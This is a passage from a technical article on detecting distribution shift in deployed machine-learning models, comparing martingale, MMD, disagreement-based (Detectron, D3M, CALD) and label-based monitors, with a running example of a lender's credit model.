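| KD-Switch, a sequential test | Not reached | Not reached | 0% |

The deep kernel is fast partly because it raises more false alarms than it should. The last two methods are sequential tests, and their results show how much a stricter guarantee can delay detection, although the martingale used a very simple betting rule. A shift can also be too subtle for any of the methods to detect reliably. When the data were computer code from different sets of repositories, Jang and colleagues' method needed 1,570 cases for a sudden shift, and no method reached 80% for a gradual one.

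### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale is a betting test based on ranks. It gives each new case a score for how strange it looks, for example its distance to the nearest earlier case. The conformal p-value is the share of all scores so far that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the analyst can bet against that pattern. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the wealth by

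1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average over all p-values is 1, as a fair bet requires.

*WATCH* runs two martingales side by side. The first uses only the inputs and detects covariate shift. The second also uses outcomes. When the first crosses a threshold, the second starts to weight the reference cases by an estimate of q(x)/p(x), so that they resemble the current ones. If p(y|x) has not changed and the weights are correct, the weighted p-values are again evenly spread and the second martingale's wealth doesn't grow. An alarm from the weighted martingale therefore means either that p(y|x) has changed or that the inputs have moved too far for the weights to correct.

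The guarantee also assumes that the next case does not depend on the order of the earlier cases, though it may depend on which cases they were. Prinster and colleagues left this assumption out of earlier versions of the paper and added it after finding a counterexample with only three observations. The assumption holds for the covariate shifts they test, where the cases are independent, but it generally fails when each case resembles the one just before it.

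Prinster and colleagues also use the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure to detect late shifts sooner. It adds a new hypothetical gambler with a wealth of 1 at every step and raises an alarm when the gamblers' total wealth reaches c. False alarms will eventually occur, but the first takes at least c cases on average. With c = 20,000 and 100 applicants a day, that is at least 200 days.

The ordinary martingale, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect changes in p(y|x) on three datasets. The Shiryaev-Roberts version, with c = 20,000, took 102, 156 and 143. These figures count cases with known outcomes, so a lender would also have to wait for the outcomes to arrive.

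Anytime validity does not protect against dependence. Repeat applications from one customer can help the classifier win bets even when there is no shift, just as they can inflate its held-out accuracy. The lender can prevent this by betting once per customer and keeping all of that customer's records out of training until the bet is settled. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* extends its approach to some observations that change over time and are not exchangeable.

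## Does a detected shift mean that the model is failing?

A shift in the inputs can raise a model's error rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. Let e(x) be the share of cases with features x that the model gets wrong. Under covariate shift this share stays the same for every x, because neither the model nor p(y|x) has changed. The overall error rate is Σ p(x) e(x) in the reference distribution and Σ q(x) e(x) in the current one, so

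change in error = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) e(x)

The error rises only if probability moves, on balance, towards inputs that the model gets wrong more often.

Suppose a lender's model is wrong about 2% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones. If the self-employed share doubles from 10% to 20%, the error rate rises from 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. If the self-employed stopped applying, the error rate would fall to 2%. A second model that is wrong about 5% of both groups would have an error rate of 5% in every case. A test on the inputs gives the same p-value for both models, because it doesn't use e(x), the model's error rate at each input.

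The formula also implies that the change in error can't exceed the total variation between P and Q times the gap between the highest and lowest e(x). In the example, this limit is 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 points, which is exactly the rise. A small total variation therefore rules out a large rise in error, as long as p(y|x) has not changed. With many features, the lender can rarely use this limit, because a classifier test gives only a lower bound on total variation. Total variation can also be large without any harm. If pensioners replaced all the salaried applicants and the model were wrong about 2% of them too, total variation would be 0.9 but the error rate would stay the same.

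A shift is harmful if it lowers the model's performance by more than a stated tolerance. The shift in the MNIST sixes was statistically clear but harmless.

### Alarms on harmless shifts

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on 14 datasets, each with a known shift. The models were prior-fitted networks (PFNs), neural networks trained on millions of artificial tables. A PFN takes labelled cases and new cases together as input and predicts the new outcomes without further training. The monitors worked on batches of 128 unlabelled cases, with thresholds set to give a 5% false-alarm rate when nothing had changed. Shifts counted as harmful if they lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, as they did in seven of the datasets.

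An MMD test detected the harmful shifts 94% of the time on average, but it also flagged five of the seven harmless shifts every time. One of those five was in the Adult Income dataset, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points.

Some of the shifts labelled harmless could matter in practice, because the 4.8-point cutoff comes from a bound on sampling error with 1,280 cases, not from how large a drop users could tolerate. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points on a bank marketing dataset, and a lender whose error rate rose from 5% to 9.4% would want an alarm. But the MMD test raised an alarm every time on Adult Income and on a dataset of diabetes patients, where accuracy did not fall at all.

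### Forcing a second model to disagree

Disagreement tests are designed to respond only to shifts that could harm the model. Suppose the training data include thousands of salaried applicants and hardly any self-employed ones. Any model that fits these data has to treat new salaried applicants similarly, but models that fit equally well can make very different predictions for the self-employed. If it is easy to train a second model that also fits the training data but disagrees with the deployed one on the current cases, the training data provide little information about those cases, and the deployed model may be wrong about them.

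Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron:

1. Train a second model of the same type on the original training data, with a small reward for disagreeing with the deployed model on each of the m current cases. Each reward is 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on all of them is worth less than getting one more training case right.
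2. Set aside the cases on which the models disagree, and train another model to disagree on the rest. Continue until there are five such models or no cases are left.
3. Compute the share of current cases on which at least one of these models disagrees with the deployed one.
4. Do the same for 100 random samples of m unseen reference cases, and report a shift if the current share is above the 95th percentile of the reference shares.

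A variant averages the predictions of all the models and uses a KS test to check whether the averaged predictions are less certain for current cases than for reference cases. The table shows how often each method detected each of three shifts at the 0.05 level, using 10 or 50 current cases without outcomes.

| Shift | Current cases | Deep-kernel MMD | Classifier test | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, uncertainty |
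|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 10 | 42% | 11% | 97% | 97% |
| | 50 | 69% | 59% | 96% | 100% |
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 10 | 9% | 15% | 24% | 45% |
| | 50 | 27% | 98% | 82% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 10 | 24% | 3% | 37% | 35% |
| | 50 | 5% | 4% | 83% | 92% |

Detectron does well with few cases partly because it uses the labelled training data, which the other two tests don't use. But all three shifts were harmful, so the experiment doesn't show whether Detectron would also flag a harmless one. Its 5% false alarm rate applies only when there is no shift at all.

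Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the test may miss harmful shifts when the deployed model is too simple for its task. A linear model fitted to thousands of past applicants, for example, can barely change its predictions for new ones, even if those predictions are badly wrong. Training the second model for too long also ruins the test, because the model eventually learns to disagree on nearly all cases in both samples. The lender also has to keep the training data and train up to 500 extra models to set the threshold.

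*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that avoids the extra training. D3M requires a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. It draws many sets of predictions from this range, measures how often each set disagrees with the model's average prediction, and keeps the highest rate. It raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with the rates for reference batches of the same size. Once the model is in use, D3M no longer needs the training data.

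D3M's developers also tested it on a shift that did little harm. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then applied it to each later half-year. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other age groups, performance fell substantially and every method detected the shift.

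D3M's results vary widely in small samples. With 50 heart patients, it detected the shift 69% of the time on average, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 33 percentage points. D3M also had an advantage in the comparison with Detectron, because its detection rates are for a 10% false alarm rate, while the Detectron figures beside them are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported for 5%.

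### CALD and its false alarms

Retraining a PFN for every batch would take far too much computation, so Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues propose CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), which adjusts only the network's last layers, in 50 small steps. These steps train the network to predict the known outcomes of a fixed set of reference cases, called the anchor, and to make predictions for the current batch that differ from the PFN's original ones.

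If the batch resembles the anchor, the two goals conflict. Each step changes the loss on the anchor by approximately

−η (‖a‖² + a·b)

where η is the step size, or learning rate, and a and b are the gradients of the anchor loss and the disagreement loss, meaning the directions in which each rises fastest. For a batch like the reference data, a·b is usually negative, which slows the fall in the anchor loss. For a very different batch, a·b is close to zero and the anchor loss falls freely. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the final anchor loss is unusually low compared with 50 runs on reference batches.

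The proof that the anchor loss ends up lower after a shift covers only extreme shifts, and its main condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers estimated it. However, when they measured a·b directly, it was less negative for shifted batches on nine of the ten, as the argument predicts.

The next table shows how often each of four monitors raised an alarm. TabPFN and TabICL are PFNs, and the confidence monitor uses the probability that the model assigns to its most likely outcome.

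| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | MMD | Confidence | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 100% | 36% | 92% | 100% |
| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 | 34% | 22% | 8% | 13% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 100% | 45% | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables Income | −3.1 | 100% | 47% | 2% | 58% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
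| CelebA | −4.5 | 46% | 37% | 73% | 3% |
| **Average, harmless** | | 83% | 55% | 53% | 43% |
| CivilComments | −7.4 | 91% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | −8.9 | 100% | 97% | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | −11.6 | 100% | 100% | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | −12.4 | 68% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | 100% | 74% | 71% | 71% |
| PACS | −27.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
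| **Average, harmful** | | 94% | 95% | 77% | 95% |

With TabICL, CALD detected as many harmful shifts as MMD and raised about half as many alarms on harmless ones. It still raised an alarm every time for the diabetes patients, even though accuracy had gone up. Monitoring the model's confidence did nearly as well as CALD. With TabPFN, CALD missed most of the harmful shifts on Camelyon17 and Waterbirds. GradOrth, a simpler gradient score that doesn't require adjusting the network, detected about as many harmful shifts as CALD did with TabPFN (76%) and raised fewer alarms on harmless ones (36%).

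CALD's figures may also be too favorable, because the researchers chose its learning rate for each dataset and model using data they knew had shifted. A lender doesn't have such data before the shift happens. With a learning rate fixed in advance, CALD guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5.9% when nothing has changed, but this guarantee doesn't cover the learning rates chosen for the table. The researchers report that a fixed learning rate gave similar average detection, with false alarm rates close to the bound.

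They also argue that no monitor of features alone can track harm perfectly. The fall in accuracy is Q(M) − P(M), where M is the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. This depends only on how much probability moves into or out of M, but a monitor of the features also responds to other movements. In one simulation, they moved all the inputs parallel to the boundary between two classes, which did no harm. CALD still raised alarms after moves of 2.1 and 7.1 standard deviations, though its alarm rate hardly changed after a move of 0.7.

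The argument is convincing for a monitor with no information about M. But a lender normally knows the outcomes in its reference sample, so it can estimate where the model goes wrong. If the samples overlap and p(y|x) has not changed, it can estimate the current error rate by importance weighting, which averages the model's errors on reference cases with weights q(x)/p(x).

### Shift size and harm in user prompts

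A larger shift is not necessarily more harmful, especially when the shifts are of different kinds. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied the English prompts in WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's language models in 2023 and 2024. Their framework, LENS, pairs old prompts with new ones from a later period, a different group of users or a different region, in 192 settings.

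In each setting, they trained one model on the old prompts and their answers, and a second on prompts like the new ones. Both models then answered 100 new prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the shift with MAUVE, a similarity score between 0 and 1 that compares two sets of texts through their embeddings. Random splits of the same prompts scored 0.96 on average.

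| New prompts from | Settings | MAUVE similarity | Old model lost | Old model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Other user groups | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Other regions | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The study's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the average rate at which the old model lost these comparisons, not a fall in accuracy. A model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison, even if nearly all its answers were good enough for the user. Over time, the old model lost only a little more often than it won.

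The old model lost twice as often on prompts from other user groups as on prompts from later periods, even though the prompts from other user groups were more similar to the training prompts. Prompts from other regions had by far the largest shift, but the loss rate on them was almost the same as for other user groups. A threshold on MAUVE would therefore rank these shifts badly. The size of the shift was a better guide in the comparisons over time, where both the shift and the loss rate tended to grow with the gap between the training and test periods.

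The design may explain part of the contrast. In the comparisons over time, the second model was trained on data from all months up to the test month, including the old ones, so the two models had more in common. In the comparisons across user groups and regions, the two models were trained on data from entirely different people or places.

### Estimating the error with a few labels

Outcomes for even a few current cases allow the lender to measure harm directly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many labels that another model has guessed. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

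(error against guessed labels, unlabelled cases) + (true error − error against guessed labels, labelled cases)

Suppose a second model guesses the outcomes of 1,000 new loans, and the deployed model disagrees with 6% of these guesses. On 50 loans with known outcomes, the deployed model is wrong on about 10% and disagrees with the second model's guesses on 8%. The deployed model's estimated error rate on the new loans is then 6% + (10% − 8%) = 8%. Bad guesses make this estimate noisier but don't bias it, because the term in parentheses corrects for them on average. The method can also use earlier data to set how much weight the guesses get.

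The monitor tracks the average error since deployment began. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound for this average exceeds an upper bound for the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. The bounds are anytime-valid, meaning that they hold however often they are checked. Because the rule includes a tolerance, even a large shift should rarely trigger an alarm if it does no harm.

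In the experiments, each time step had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The table shows when the true average error passed the limit and approximately when each monitor raised an alarm.

| Task | Limit passed | Guessed and true labels | True labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Answering harder questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

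The guessed labels shortened the delay by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. A monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm for the noisy images during the experiment. Zhang and colleagues point out that such monitors can guarantee their false alarm rate only by assuming that the deployed model's probabilities or the guessed labels are reliable in some specific way, which is hard to check. Their own guarantee needs no such assumption, but the experiments allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

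Averaging the error rate since deployment also makes the monitor slow to respond to a late shift. Suppose the lender's limit is 10%, and the error rate is 5% for 600 steps and then jumps to 20%. The average takes another 300 steps to reach the limit, even if the lender knows every outcome.

The labelled cases must also be a random sample of the current ones. A lender can't use just the earliest outcomes, because loans that default within a few months are not typical of all loans. It also never observes outcomes for the applicants it turned down.

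### Changed customers or broken data?

The recorded inputs can also shift when the customers have not changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them leave. Recorded activity also falls if the software fails to match some users with their listening history and fills in zeros, but this doesn't make more of them leave. The first problem may call for retraining the model, while the second calls for repairing the data.

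The two causes also require different methods of estimating the model's performance. Importance weighting assumes that people with the same recorded features leave at the same rate as before. After a matching failure this is false, because many users with a recorded activity of zero are actually active. Optimal transport instead pairs current cases with reference cases and assigns the reference outcomes to the current cases. It assumes that the recorded values have changed but the outcomes have not.

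The table shows each method's average error in estimating the model's F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who leave with the share of actual leavers the model identifies.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed for half of users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
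| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well only for the kind of change it assumes. When both kinds of change occurred, assuming that performance had stayed the same was better than using either method.

Leest and colleagues instead reproduce the changes in reference data with known outcomes. They use the data pipeline's records, such as a log of failed matches, to introduce the same faults at the same rate. Then they reweight the cases using only features that the faults have not affected, run the model and score its predictions. They estimate how much a repair would help by repeating the calculation with one fault removed.

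On the subscriber data, when values were missing, this method's estimates of the F1 score were off by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.10 for importance weighting and 0.11 for assuming no change. In a 12-week illustration with five faults, a matching failure affected many users in week 6 but had little effect on performance. A changed table of payment types had the largest effect that week. The size of a data fault, like the size of a shift, is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms performance.

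The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left nearly doubled. The faults were simulated, and most of the experiments assumed that the engineers had identified all of them. When there were four faults and the method was given only some of them, its estimates were less accurate.

### Why watch the inputs anyway?

Inputs are available immediately, but outcomes may not be known for months or years. A bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation or a disputed payment, and a subscriber counts as lost only after a period of inactivity.

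Shifts in the inputs can also be easier to detect than the harm they cause. In the first example, the self-employed share doubled and the error rate rose from 4.8% to 7.6%. If the lender knows the old rates precisely, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level needs about 70 new applicants to detect the change in the self-employed share with 80% power. Detecting the rise in the error rate takes about 420 applicants with known outcomes.

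Checks on the inputs are particularly good at finding broken pipelines. If half of all incomes become zero, a histogram or a count of zeros will show the fault on the first day. The lender should usually repair it even if the model's accuracy has barely fallen, because other systems may use the same data and the next model may be trained on it.

The lender can also monitor for harm by using past outcomes to sort applicants into groups with low, medium and high error rates, then tracking each group's share of new applications. If the error rate within each group has stayed the same, the lender can estimate the harm by putting these shares into the formula for the change in error. Applicants unlike anyone in the reference sample belong in a separate group, because the lender has no error rate for them.

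When an input alarm goes off, the lender can check the pipeline first and then obtain outcomes for a random sample of the affected cases. Experts may be able to label a sample of medical scans within days, but a lender has to wait for loan outcomes, so it may have to review the affected applications by hand or lend more cautiously before it knows whether the model is failing.
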